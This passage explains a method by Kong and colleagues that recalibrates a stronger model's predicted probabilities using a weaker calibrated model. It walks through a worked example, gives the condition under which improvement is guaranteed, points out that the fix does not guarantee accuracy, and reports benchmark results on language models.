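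In their example, two models predict whether investments will double in value. The stronger model gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance, or 40% on average. The weaker model gives every investment a 50% chance. If the weaker model is calibrated, half the investments will double, so the stronger model's average is 10 points too low. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, raises its predictions to 20% and 80%.

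This lowers the average squared error by 0.01, no matter how the successes are divided between the two groups. In general, Kong and colleagues prove that improvement can be guaranteed if and only if the two models' full predictions contradict each other, meaning that no set of true frequencies would make both models calibrated.

However, a guaranteed improvement in the probabilities does not determine accuracy. Suppose the stronger model predicts that the investments in the 80% group will double and those in the 20% group won't. Its average confidence is 80%. But its accuracy would be 100% if every investment in the first group doubled and none in the second did, and zero if the reverse happened. Either way, half of all the investments would double, so the weaker model would be calibrated.

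The results on real questions were more encouraging. The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks, in tests on three families of language models with about 8 billion weights each. It mostly preserved the stronger models' accuracy. An estimate based on average confidence should therefore often improve, though some of the gap remains.

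The method gets its information about the true labels from the weaker model, so that model must be calibrated on the target data, or at least better calibrated than the stronger one. Kong and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge or a small labelled set could support this assumption. If the labelled set is a random sample of the target data, the developer could also use it with prediction-powered inference to correct the stronger model's average confidence directly, without assuming that either model is calibrated.
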